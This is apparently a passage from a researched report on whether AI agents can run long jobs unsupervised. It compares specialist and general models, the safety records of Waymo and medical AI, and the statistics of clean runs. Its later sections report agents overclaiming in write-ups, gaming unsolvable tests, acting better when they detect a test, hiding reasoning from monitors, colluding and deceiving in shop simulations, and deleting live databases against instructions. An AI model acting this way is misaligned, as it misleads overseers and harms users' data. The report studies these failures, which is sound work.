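| Deliveries, shopping and travel (VitaBench) | 26.0 | 44.2 | 38.8 |
| Following exact instructions (IFBench) | 70.2 | 82.0 | 80.6 |
| Difficult web searches (SEAL-0) | 41.4 | 54.1 | 56.4 |

Training in a field helped a lot, and the specialists were usually at least as good in their own fields as the combined model, Agents-A1. But most of the gaps were small, and Agents-A1 did better at difficult web searches. A company with one well-defined job might gain a little from using the specialist. For a job that mixes search, calculation and customer requests, it could use Agents-A1 instead of having to choose between specialists. The experiment doesn't show how well either would work in a field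 its developers hadn't planned for, because the researchers trained Agents-A1 in all six fields they wanted it to handle.

The team also reports that Agents-A1 can match general models with around a trillion parameters. It scored higher than Kimi K2.6, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.5 on five of 16 tests. On three of those five, Agents-A1 could use tools and the larger models couldn't. The researchers didn't give the larger models tools because tools can worsen the performance of a model that hasn't trained with them, but the difference still weakens the comparison. The claim to match much larger models is most convincing for web search and following instructions, where all the models worked under similar conditions.

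Other developers of small specialist models have tested them mainly against models of similar size. Manohararajah and Thangarasa report that their company's 4-billion-parameter agent beat eight open models of similar size on τ³-bench, which tests whether a model can follow a written policy over several exchanges while using tools. Their financial model beat seven such models on nine of ten tests. These results come from the vendor itself and don't show how its models would compare with a leading general-purpose model.

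### The same model with more tools

Some evidence that people could cite in favour of domain-trained models is really about how a company uses a general one. In *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (February 2026), Li, Ming and colleagues introduced General AgentBench, which combines 496 tasks in search, coding, reasoning and tool use. They tested ten models in two settings. In the specialised setting, the agent had only the tools for its kind of task. In the general setting, it had the tools for every kind of task and had to work out which ones it needed.

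Most models' average scores fell by about 10% to 30%. GPT-5's score fell from 60.9 to 47.1, a relative drop of 23%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost only 7%, while Gemini 2.5 Flash lost 31%. Each model had the same weights in both settings, so the drop measures the effect of making an agent choose from a large set of tools, not the effect of domain training. This gives the shop chain a reason to remove tools that the repair doesn't need, whichever model it uses.

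However, limiting the tools can keep an agent from finding a better method. Claude Sonnet 4.5's score on one search test rose from 16.2 to 23.1 in the general setting. In another case, an agent looking for information about an AI model made six ordinary web searches and found only a superficial description. With every tool available, it found one that searches a public catalogue of models, which gave it much more detail.

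Giving the agents more time didn't reliably make up for the harder setting. When Li and colleagues forced agents to continue working, scores often rose at first and then levelled off or fell. Some agents that had found the right answer in a short run failed on the same task in a longer one. The researchers attribute this to the growing history of earlier work and to ordinary variation between runs. Making several attempts raised the chance that at least one was correct, but the agents often failed to choose the correct one.

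### Robots

Robotics allows an unusually direct comparison, because a language model with no special training in robotics can now control a robot arm. *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports 2,100 trials of GPT-6 Astra on the 42 simulated tasks in the RoboDojo benchmark. The model used camera images to choose where the arm should go, and ordinary software without machine learning turned those choices into movements. The paper compares the results with published scores for 40 models that other teams had trained to control robots.

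GPT-6 Astra had the highest average, a success rate of 22.5%. DM0.5, the best of the robot-trained models, scored 19.3%. But the two had very different strengths:

| Kind of task | GPT-6 Astra | DM0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended | 31.0% | 2.1% |
| Generalising to varied scenes | 30.5% | 11.0% |
| Using memory | 38.7% | 47.4% |
| Precise movement | 4.0% | 16.8% |
| Longer tasks | 8.3% | 19.5% |
| Average | 22.5% | 19.3% |

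The general model's overall lead depends on the open-ended tasks. Without them, DM0.5 would lead by 23.7% to 20.4%. On longer tasks, another robot-trained model, GalaxeaVLA, succeeded 32.3% of the time, about four times as often as GPT-6 Astra. In a mahjong task, GPT-6 Astra identified the right tile but never completed the task because it couldn't move the arm accurately enough. GalaxeaVLA succeeded in 90% of its attempts.

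The comparison wasn't perfectly equal, because the language models received a written description of each task and its scoring, and the robot-trained models didn't. The descriptions weren't enough by themselves, since GPT-5.5 also received them and succeeded in only 0.9% of trials. These comparisons also go out of date quickly, since a researcher who had tested only GPT-5.5 would have concluded that general models were nearly useless for this work. Failures are also more serious with real robots, and Zhang and colleagues report that unsafe actions damaged equipment in their physical tests.

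*Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026) provides evidence about how narrow a robot-trained model should be. It describes a system from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the company Anyverse Dynamics, tested on 100 simulated household tasks with ten attempts at each. A single model used for all the tasks succeeded in 27.2% of attempts. When the researchers instead chose a model and settings for each task from a bank of specialised models, the success rate rose to 40.6%.

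That comparison favours specialisation, but choosing the best model for each task can make a bank of models look better than it is. If two models each succeed 30% of the time and a researcher tests each one ten times, the better score will average about 38%. The robot researchers selected their results from batches of evaluation runs, so luck may explain some of the 13-point gain. On a separate hidden set of tests, the robot-control model alone succeeded 31% of the time.

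The household robots also did better when a general model supervised them. Adding Qwen3.8-27B, along with tools for diagnosing mistakes and a component trained to correct them, raised the success rate on the public tasks from 40.6% to 45.4%. The general model tracked the goal and suggested what to change after a failure, while the specialised models produced the movements. On the hidden tests, the researchers had to use a much smaller supervisor because of memory limits, and the gain was only about one percentage point.

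Training on particular failures made a much larger difference when a real robot tried to make coffee. After the robot failed at one of two steps in handling the filter, trying again worked in 14 of 100 trials at one step and 8 of 100 at the other. Adding a component that used the history of recent movements raised these figures to 94 and 82. Recovery here depended more on practice with a known problem than on broad knowledge, though such practice would probably help less with unforeseen faults.

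### Tasks that take hours

Very little of this evidence comes from long unsupervised work. The medical comparisons use single questions or short sequences of them. General AgentBench tests longer chains of tool use, and the household robot tasks last an average of about eight minutes in simulation. The robots work without human help, but success at an eight-minute chore is little evidence of whether an agent can remember why it rejected a repair two days earlier.

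MLE-Bench-Lite, one of the tests the Shanghai team used, is a better guide. It gives an agent up to 12 hours to compete in each of 22 past data-science competitions. The agent receives the data and a task description, then must build and train its own models and submit predictions. Its score is the share of competitions in which it would have won at least a bronze medal.

Agents-A1 won medals in 43.9% of the competitions, up from 24.2% for the model it started from, so the extra training helped on long tasks too. But the larger general models did much better, with Kimi K2.6 winning medals in 62.1%, DeepSeek V4 Pro in 63.6% and GPT-5.5 in 72.7%. *Scaling the Horizon, Not the Parameters* attributes the gap to the need, in a complete engineering project, to keep the goal stable, remember past decisions and avoid repeating failed experiments, all of which the pipeline repair also requires.

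In one 12-hour run, Agents-A1 built a system to detect whale calls in sound recordings. At first, the system ranked a recording with a call above one without a call only 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. That rose to over 99% after the agent made several improvements, including adjusting the training when it noticed that the test recordings came from a different period. The researchers picked this run as an example, so it doesn't show how often such projects succeed. But in this case, an agent with fairly broad training created a narrow model for the part of the job that needed one. Similarly, an agent repairing the pipeline could write and test a small date converter instead of reading every date itself.

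General agents still have trouble matching methods that experts built for a particular field. *NatureBench* (2026) compared ten coding agents with the best results published in *Nature*-family journals. By its combined measure, agents matched the published result on 60% of tasks in relational reasoning, but on only 17.9% in biomedical modelling and 18.2% in molecular design. The ten agents did poorly in largely the same fields, which suggests that switching to another general model wouldn't remove the gap.

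In the clearest result for work lasting hours, large general models outperformed a much smaller model with extra training. The comparison doesn't show which kind of training is better, because the general models had roughly 30 times as many parameters, and it included no trillion-parameter model tuned only for machine-learning engineering. A company choosing today can still use the result, since it has to pick from the models that exist, but the ranking will probably change when someone releases a larger domain-trained model or a better general one.

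## Narrow systems that already work without supervision

In a few jobs, machines already act without anyone reviewing their decisions first. Driverless taxis carry paying passengers, and some doctors' offices use software that decides whether a person with diabetes needs to see an eye specialist. These jobs are much shorter than the pipeline repair, but the people who approved the systems had to decide how much evidence was enough, and the shop chain must decide the same about its agent.

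### Waymo's driverless taxis

Waymo, a sister company of Google, opened its driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020 and has since expanded to other cities. Engineers class its cars as Level 4, which means they do all the driving without human supervision, but only under certain conditions, called their operating domain. The cities in Waymo's published crash record get hardly any snow, so the record provides no evidence about how the cars drive in it.

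Waymo reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel by the end of June 2026. It compares their crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas:

| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag opens in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |

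By these figures, human drivers would have had about 58 crashes with a serious injury or death over the same distance, and Waymo's cars had about three. Waymo's cars had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections than human drivers would have had, but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes. The counts include crashes that were the other driver's fault.

The comparison depends on how Waymo calculates the human crash rate. It starts with police reports and estimates of the miles people drive, and keeps only passenger vehicles on the kinds of road its taxis use, leaving out freeways. It counts crashed vehicles instead of crashes. If two people each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there is one crash in 200 miles, but each driver crashes once in 100 miles. The rate per driver is the fair comparison for a single taxi. Waymo also gives more weight to the neighbourhoods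 where its taxis drive most, because busy areas have more crashes.

The largest adjustment raises the human rate to account for injury crashes that nobody reports to the police, which the US road safety regulator estimates are 32% of all injury crashes. Without this correction, the human rate would be about 2.6 per million miles and Waymo's advantage would shrink from 82% to about 74%. Waymo can't adjust for the time of day, although late-night driving is riskier. The human rate also includes drunk and drowsy drivers, so a lower rate for Waymo doesn't prove that its cars are safer than a sober, attentive person.

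The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group that US car insurers fund, compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), which covers about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. The researchers read the companies' crash reports and kept only crashes that an ordinary driver would probably have reported to the police. Waymo's cars had 64 of these, 68% fewer per mile than human drivers. This result relies on the researchers' judgement, but they would have had to miss more than two thirds of Waymo's qualifying crashes for the advantage to disappear. Their figure for injury crashes, 81% fewer, is very close to Waymo's own.

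Results differed by city, with 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix, 35% fewer in San Francisco and 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study of 25.3 million miles in which Waymo had 92% fewer insurance claims for injuries than human drivers overall and 90% fewer than people driving the newest cars.

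Other driverless car companies don't publish their mileage, so nobody can calculate their crash rates in the same way. IIHS's president thinks the US reporting system isn't good enough to monitor a large expansion of driverless cars.

### Help from people, and known failures

In a 2024 blog post about its "fleet response" team, Waymo explained that a car in a confusing situation can send a question to a remote worker, who looks through its cameras and answers or suggests a route. The car's software stays in control of the driving. The work is still unsupervised because nobody approves each move, but the crash record reflects the performance of both the cars and the remote workers.

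This arrangement failed in December 2025, when a power cut put out traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo said its cars could treat a dark light as a four-way stop but sometimes requested confirmation from a person. So many cars sent requests at once that the answers came late, and stopped cars blocked traffic. An overnight agent that emails the engineer when it is unsure would have a similar problem if 50 loads failed together.

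Some of the cars' other mistakes came from faults in the software they all share. In December 2023, a Waymo car in Phoenix hit a pickup truck being towed at an odd angle, and a few minutes later a second Waymo hit the same truck. In late 2025, the company recalled its software because cars had driven past stopped school buses. The school district in Austin had recorded at least 19 cases, some of them after Waymo had updated the software to prevent this. These cases would barely show up in injury statistics, but most parents would consider them serious.

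Waymo's crashes are also increasing as its fleet grows. *Waymo triplicó los choques de sus robotaxis en Los Ángeles* (Enrico, 2026) reports that they tripled in Los Angeles, although the rate per mile fell and most were minor.

### Screening for diabetic eye disease

Diabetes can damage the retina and eventually cause blindness, but early treatment usually prevents this, so people with diabetes need regular eye examinations. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) tested software that does the first examination without an eye doctor. A staff member photographs the patient's eyes, and the software either refers the patient to a specialist or tells them to come back in a year. If the photographs are too poor, it gives no result.

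The trial enrolled 900 people with no previous diagnosis of the disease at ten primary care sites. The software caught 87.2% of those who had more than mild disease and cleared 90.7% of those who didn't, measured against specialists who had more detailed images. Both results beat targets the researchers had set in advance. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised the system in April 2018, the first time it had allowed software to make such a decision without a doctor interpreting the images.

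The software missed about one in eight people with the disease. This was acceptable because the disease usually progresses slowly, patients come back for another test, and many would otherwise not have been examined at all. Wolf, Channa and colleagues (2024) tested that last point in a randomised trial of 164 young people with diabetes. Everyone offered the autonomous examination completed it, compared with 22% of those referred to an eye doctor.

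But good results for one product don't show that similar ones work. Lee and colleagues (2021) ran seven automated screening systems on images from nearly 24,000 US veterans. The worst system caught 51% of people with disease, and the best caught 86%. All seven did the same narrow task, so narrow training can't explain the difference.

### A large trial that didn't test AI alone

A Swedish trial of breast screening, with about 106,000 women, was far larger than the trial of eye screening. An AI rated each woman's risk and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist then read the low-risk images, and two read the high-risk ones. In the final results, published in *The Lancet* in January 2026, Gommers and colleagues report that the usual two radiologists found 73.8% of cancers at screening, while radiologists with AI support found 80.5% with no more false alarms.

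This is strong evidence for giving radiologists AI support, but at least one radiologist looked at every woman's images, so the trial can't show how many cancers the AI would have missed if nobody had looked at the images it rated low-risk. Records of an agent that works with an engineer have the same limitation.

### The rule of three

Suppose a system has completed *n* jobs without a failure. If it fails each job with probability *p*, and one failure doesn't make another more likely, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably consistent with the record, set this chance equal to 5%:

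(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

Statisticians call this the rule of three, and the earlier figure of about 300 repairs without a failure to show 99% reliability comes from it. After only 100 jobs without a failure, an evaluator can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3%.

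People have about 0.21 crashes with a serious injury or death per million miles, so by the same rule a company would need about 14 million miles without one (3 divided by 0.21) to show that its cars do better. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) covers 6.1 million miles of self-driving with trained operators aboard, and concludes that this was enough to detect moderate to large differences in minor collisions. Waymo opened its driverless service that year, before there were convincing statistics on serious injuries, so its decision must have rested partly on other evidence. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) describes comparisons with human driving as only one of many methods the company used.

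Comparing death rates takes much more driving. In 2016, Kalra and Paddock at the RAND Corporation calculated that a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that it was no more deadly than human drivers.

### How Utah is phasing in acne prescriptions

In October 2026, Utah began a 12-month pilot in which an app from Nolla Health prescribes topical acne treatments. The patient answers questions and scans their face from five angles, and the app calculates how severe the acne is. The app treats only mild to moderate cases and refers the rest to a doctor, according to *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor* (Sunil, 2026).

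The app gains independence in stages, which ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026) describes from the company's announcement:

| Stage | What physicians review |
|---|---|
| First 100 patients | Two physicians approve every prescription before the patient gets it |
| Up to 500 patients | One physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly |
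| After that | A physician reviews a 10% sample each month, and every case with a side effect or an escalation |

To move to the next stage, the app must agree with physicians at least 95% of the time and cause no serious harm, and the state must approve in writing. If none of the first 100 patients comes to serious harm, the true rate of harm could still be as high as about 3% by the rule of three, or 0.6% after 500 patients without serious harm. If the app agrees with physicians in exactly 95 of 100 cases, its true agreement rate could plausibly be as low as 89%. This evidence would be too weak for a dangerous drug, but it is easier to accept for acne creams because doctors already know their risks well.

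The state's contract with Nolla, Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), also limits the company to the services in the approved proposal and forbids it to use its terms of service to escape liability for physical harm. Nolla needs the state's written agreement before its app can prescribe for another condition.

Nolla's model is probably domain-trained. Athletech News reported that the company's technology had been trained on more than a million dermatology cases, and Nolla Health calls its AI proprietary. But both descriptions are of the company's earlier service, so the Utah app could use a different model or add a general one to handle the questions.

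Utah's other prescribing pilot shows that a narrow job doesn't require a specialised image model. Since January, Doctronic has been testing an AI that renews prescriptions for about 190 common drugs. Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) describes the AI as based on a large language model, and the Utah Department of Commerce's *Doctronic Final Agreement* (2026) requires the company to tell patients they are dealing with generative AI. Doctronic may have trained it further on medical text, but the state sets the limits and doesn't let the system write new prescriptions or renew controlled drugs.

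The evidence that impressed the state was only loosely related to this job. In a study by the company, the AI reached the same diagnosis as clinicians in four out of five urgent-care cases and chose a compatible treatment in 99%. Neither figure measures how well the AI notices that a patient should stop taking a drug. In April, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board signed a letter urging the state to suspend the pilot. As the state pointed out in its reply, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (Utah Department of Commerce, 2026), a physician was still reviewing every renewal, so the AI had not yet worked unsupervised.

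### When every trial is a week of work

An acne prescription takes the app 10 to 15 minutes, and Waymo's cars completed about 51,000 rides a day in California in September (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). Long jobs produce trials much more slowly. The table shows how many clean runs an agent would need, and how much expert time they would take if each run were a job that takes a person a week and an expert had to do the same job to provide a correct result for comparison.

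| Success rate to show | Clean runs needed | Expert time |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | about 7 months |
| 99% | 299 | about 6 years |
| 99.9% | 2,995 | about 60 years |

At $100 an hour, the expert time for 99% would cost about $1.2 million. Checking is often quicker than doing the work, and if it took one day instead of five, the cost would fall to about $240,000. Several experts could share the checking, and the agents could run at the same time, but the company would still have to find 299 suitable jobs.

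An agent also has to be much better than the target to have a good chance of passing. One that just meets the 99% target has only a 5% chance of completing 299 jobs without a failure, while one that succeeds 99.9% of the time has a 74% chance. Allowing one failure would make the test easier to pass but raise the number of runs to about 470.

The arithmetic also works only if the trials are independent and the system stays the same. Trials can fail to be independent because every copy of a model has the same weaknesses, as with the two cars that hit the same truck. If a supplier changes its date format for 50 shop chains in the same week, an agent working for all of them may make the same mistake 50 times. AI companies also replace their general models every few months, so a record that takes two years to build would mostly describe models that nobody uses any more. Waymo updates its software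 too, but this is less of a problem because it gets new evidence so quickly.

### Where the trust came from

Narrow training probably helped these systems perform well, but it isn't what made them trustworthy. Waymo's rival Cruise also built a system only for driving and ran its cars without drivers in San Francisco. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) found that in the two companies' early driverless miles there, Waymo crashed less often per mile than human ride-hail drivers, while Cruise crashed significantly more often. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits in October 2023, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had hit.

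A fixed operating domain wasn't enough either, since Cruise had one. It mattered mainly because it made the trials comparable. Waymo's first and millionth rides in Phoenix are similar enough that each is evidence about the other, and both can be compared with the human crash rate on the same streets. The best evidence for leaving these machines unsupervised came from many similar trials in which the machine acted alone and someone could tell whether it had failed. People demanded more trials when a failure would be worse. Those who favour narrow systems because they can do less harm are right on this point, since a limited job needs less proof.

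None of this requires a domain-trained model, so a general agent could earn trust the same way on a repeated job. Suppose the chain lets an agent check the nightly load, rerun it if it fails and do nothing else. The engineer could approve every rerun at first, then review them the next morning, and later look at only a sample. After 300 nights without a wrong decision, the chain would have fairly good evidence that the agent errs on fewer than 1% of nights. It would have much less evidence about how the agent handles failed loads, because there may have been only ten of them. The engineer could gather more by deliberately breaking the load in a copy of the system.

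The two-day repair is much harder to test this way. The next repair will involve a different combination of faults, so a success this time is weak evidence that the agent will manage the next one. The chain could keep separate records for the parts that recur, such as converting dates and reloading rows, but agents that do well on separate stages often do worse when they must build on their own earlier work. Deciding which of finance's corrections to keep may come up only a few times a year, and at that rate the agent would need decades to accumulate 300 clean decisions.

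A lower standard is more realistic if the agent works on a copy and the engineer decides whether to use the result. Twenty-nine repairs without a failure would show a success rate of at least 90%, and a software company with a few hundred customers could collect that many within months. It could then offer the agent for overnight repairs, still without access to the live records, much as Utah started with acne creams.

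## Whether failures are noticed when nobody is watching

The pipeline's first fault did so much damage because nobody noticed it. For three weeks a program dropped rows without raising an error, and finance kept using the totals. If the load had crashed on the first night, the engineer would have dealt with the new date format the next morning. Likewise, an agent that fails overnight can either stop and leave a message about what went wrong or report that the totals are right when they aren't.

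### Two agents with the same success rate

Suppose two agents each attempt 50 repairs and succeed at 40. The first agent reports its ten failures, so the engineer knows which repairs to redo. The second reports 50 successes, so the engineer has to check every repair to find the ten failures, which takes 100 hours at two hours per check. If nobody checks, ten sets of wrong figures go to finance.

More generally, suppose an agent succeeds with probability *s*, admits a share *d* of its failures, and never reports a failure when it has succeeded. The chance that its report of success is true is then

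*s* / (*s* + (1 − *s*)(1 − *d*))

| Success rate | Admits no failures | Admits 90% | Admits 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | 35% | 84% | 98% |
| 80% | 80% | 98% | 99.8% |
| 95% | 95% | 99.5% | 99.9% |

The success rate in the first row matches OpenAI's October figure for tasks of four to eight hours. Even at that rate, an agent that admitted 99% of its failures would give more trustworthy reports than one that succeeded 95% of the time and admitted none.

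An agent can only admit a failure it has noticed. If it misunderstands why the finance team made a correction, it may overwrite the correction and report success, with no sign of trouble in its logs. Most evidence on overclaiming concerns failures the agent had noticed or could have found in its own records.

### Write-ups that oversell

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), published by Epoch AI in October 2026, tested whether agents could invent a new way of training language models. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each had 3,000 hours on AI chips and no internet access. The researchers compared the models' results with a recent human method that neither model had seen. After an adjustment for slower training, Sol achieved 15% of the human method's improvement, apparently by copying older techniques. Fable 5's method didn't help.

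The models' write-ups gave a better impression of their work than the transcripts did. When progress stalled, both models repeated nearly identical training runs, which can make a useless method look good by chance. If scores vary from run to run with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will average about 1.5 points above the true level. The transcripts show that both models recognised this. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model being trained), but its write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's write-up didn't mention its own.

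Owen and Bye say the write-ups weren't directly untrue. The models overclaimed by leaving things out, which is harder to catch because a reader could check every sentence and find nothing false. The write-up by GPT-6 Astra, a newer model, didn't mention that it had based its method on the human one, which it had probably seen in training.

This was one very hard task, so it can't show how often agents overclaim in ordinary work. Owen and Bye also couldn't tell how much of the overclaiming was deliberate cheating rather than confusion. But overclaiming matters most when agents fail, so it is reasonable to look for it on a task this hard.

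Results from more ordinary coding are better. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.8 was much less likely than its earlier models to leave flawed code unreported. In one test, a model summarises the record of a coding session that contains failures a user would probably miss, such as tests that didn't pass. Opus 4.8 omitted them 3.7% of the time. If an agent with a 35% success rate omitted its failures that rarely, about 94% of its reports of success would be true. The real figure would be lower, because the test only includes failures that appear in the record.

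Newer models haven't improved in every respect. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, the next model in the line, reports that the model confidently gave answers it was unsure of in a surprising number of cases. Opus 5 was more accurate overall than Opus 4.8 but invented facts slightly more often. After expert teams used Claude Mythos 5.2 in a biology exercise before its release, Anthropic concluded that the model was "poorly calibrated with regard to novelty" and tended to present minor variations on existing work as new (quoted in Mowshowitz, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

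### Cheating on the check

An agent can also satisfy the check without doing the work. The Decoder reports that METR found so much of this in GPT-5.6 Sol that its estimates of the model's time horizon ranged from 11.3 hours to over 270, depending on how it treated the attempts to cheat. METR didn't consider any of these figures reliable.

Developers measure this behaviour with coding problems that have no honest solution, so a model can pass only by gaming the test and should instead report that the problem is impossible. According to notes on Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, *Section 4a*, the model gamed 37.5% of these problems, compared with 45% for Opus 4.6. Telling the models not to do this reduced the rates to 20% for Mythos Preview and 37.5% for Opus 4.6. The missing supplier file in the pipeline would be a similar test, since no honest repair can recover sales figures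 that never arrived.

By November the rates on such tests looked much lower, but some of the improvement may depend on the model recognising a test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) ran Claude Fable 5.2 on tasks that offer an opportunity to cheat. It cheated in about 10% of attempts, a third of the rate for Claude Opus 5.5. On one task where it did cheat, adding a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour reduced the rate from 34% to 7%. The same line barely affected the previous model, Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%.

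These are tentative results from a couple of days' work. If they hold up, the rate without the extra line is the better guide to the pipeline, because nothing in the pipeline tells the agent that it is being tested. Perhaps more worrying, Fable 5.2's explanations were so convincing that peralice at first thought the graders had wrongly accused it. Closer reading showed that the model had described its solutions with slightly different numbers from those in its code. An engineer skimming the agent's summary on Wednesday morning could easily make the same mistake.

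Anthropic's own tests also suggest that Mythos 5.2, which is the same underlying model, often recognises tests. In 43% of audit transcripts, the model treated the situation as a test and this shaped a real choice, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. But *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that Anthropic gives little indication of whether this made the model behave better or worse. Until somebody measures this effect, low rates of misbehaviour in tests are weaker evidence of how the model behaves when nobody is watching.

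OpenAI's results are mixed too. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 of the company's own coding tasks. Astra was also less likely to put incriminating information in its written reasoning, and it could sometimes evade the monitors when researchers told it to. OpenAI thinks Astra is better behaved, but if the flags relied on that reasoning, some of the drop could come from misbehaviour becoming harder to see.

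Agents have acted outside the environments their developers authorised. After disclosures of such incidents, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models "low" instead of "very low".

### Months in charge of a shop

Most of these tests last hours or days. Andon Labs, a company that evaluates AI safety, has run much longer trials in which an agent manages a small business.

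Vending-Bench is a simulation in which an agent orders stock for a vending machine, sets prices and pays a daily fee. In the first results, from February 2025, Claude 3.5 Sonnet turned $500 into an average of about $2,200, more than the one person who tried it. But Claude's worst run ended below $500, and every model had runs that went wrong, for example after the agent misread a delivery schedule, and rarely recovered.

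A year later, Claude Opus 4.6 made $8,017 on a second version of the test, up from a previous best of $5,478. *Anthropic Releases Claude Opus 4.6 System Card* (2026), a summary of the company's results, adds that the model's drive to win led to price collusion, deception and false claims. An owner who checked only the bank balance would have seen a large improvement and missed this conduct. More thinking didn't always earn more. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 reports that the model did best at "high" effort, not "max".

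In the first phase of Project Vend, in 2025, Andon Labs and Anthropic also had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a real shop, which consisted of a fridge and some baskets of snacks in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, had to keep the shop stocked, set prices and avoid bankruptcy. It lost money, sold tungsten cubes well below cost and at one point claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer.

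The second phase used Claude Sonnet 4 and then 4.5, with better tools for tracking stock and customers. According to Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), weeks at a loss largely disappeared, and the business expanded to New York and London. One of the most useful changes was a simple procedure that required Claudius to check prices and delivery times with its research tools before quoting them. It then quoted higher prices and longer delivery times, which were more realistic.

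Some of the remaining mistakes would not have shown up in the accounts until much later. An engineer asked Claudius to lock in a price for a large quantity of onions to be delivered in January. Claudius was about to agree when another employee pointed out that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. Claudius also accepted an unsupported claim about a staff vote and announced that an employee had become chief executive. Anthropic's staff were deliberately testing the agent, so the shop faced more trickery than most, but it also had far more people watching it. They stocked the shelves, and Claudius had to ask a person before buying anything.

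In April 2026, Andon Labs opened a larger shop in San Francisco with an AI manager called Luna, a $100,000 budget and a three-year lease.

### What people catch while they watch

Programmers also catch many of these failures. In Anthropic's 2026 study of agent autonomy, experienced users of Claude Code interrupted it at a rate that would average nearly two interruptions in a 20-turn job. Some interruptions only add information or reflect a change of mind, but others correct the agent, and nobody is there to do that overnight. On the most complex tasks, the agent also stopped to ask questions more than twice as often as people interrupted it. Overnight, those questions go unanswered until morning, which is inconvenient but leaves the failure visible.

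People were nevertheless letting agents run for longer. The length of the very longest turns nearly doubled in the three months to January 2026.

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs a community for software founders, posted about building an app with a coding agent from the company Replit. He had told it not to change anything without permission, but it deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives. It then told him that he couldn't restore the data, but he tried anyway and succeeded. Lemkin also complained that the agent had invented data to cover up bugs. Invented records can pass for real ones for months, so they are harder to notice than a missing database.

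In early 2026 Alexey Grigorev, who runs free online courses in data engineering, described letting Claude Code manage his site's move to new servers. The agent ran a command that destroyed the live system, including the database and its automatic backups. The failure was obvious because the site went down. Amazon's support staff recovered the data about a day later. Grigorev blamed himself for relying too much on the agent.

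### Tests the agent can't change

The easiest protection to add is an automatic test that runs outside the agent's control. In the pipeline, the harness could compare each day's totals with the till records and reject any report of success until they match. The verifier in Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0 similarly rejected the report each time an agent claimed too early that it had finished.

An agent may still fit its work to the test instead of the job. On one programming task, peralice saw Fable 5.2 add optimisations designed for the specific examples in the evaluation. The shop chain could make this harder by hiding some of the till records from the agent and using them only for the final check.

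Tests also cover only what somebody thought to test. METR (2026) judged Mythos 5.2 "a substantial step above" Fable 5.1 on tasks that can be verified, and did not make the same claim about other work. If models keep improving fastest on work that a program can check, tests will miss a growing share of their remaining failures.

### A second model as checker

A second model can look for problems that nobody wrote a test for, but it may share the first model's weaknesses. In Project Vend, Anthropic gave Claudius, the AI agent running a shop, a manager called Seymour Cash, partly to stop it from giving discounts. Both agents ran on the same model. Cash refused over a hundred requests for lenient treatment of customers but approved about eight times as many. Anthropic concluded that the shop may have made money despite Cash's management.

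A second checker helps much less if it shares the first one's weaknesses. As a rough calculation, suppose one checker misses 10% of bad repairs. Adding a second that also misses 10%, but has unrelated weaknesses, cuts the share missed to 1%. If the second instead misses 80% of what the first misses, the share falls only to 8%. The AI judge accepted nearly three times as many freelance projects as people did, which is another reason not to rely on a single model's approval.

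A narrow checker might do better on some mistakes. A small model trained only to recognise commands that delete or overwrite records could check every step with little compute, and because it was trained differently from the agent, it would probably make different mistakes. But it would have to raise very few false alarms. If it raised one on 1% of harmless steps, a 300-step repair would have a 95% chance of at least one, and a harness that stopped at every alarm would let only about one repair in 20 finish. For nine in ten to finish, the rate would have to be about one in 3,000. Such a checker also couldn't detect whether the agent had kept the right corrections, because that requires understanding the job.

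AI companies already use monitoring models on a large scale. OpenAI monitors GPT-6 Astra whenever customers let it use tools, and its internal system alerts people who can stop the work. The shop chain would need somebody on call, or a rule that automatically pauses the agent until morning.

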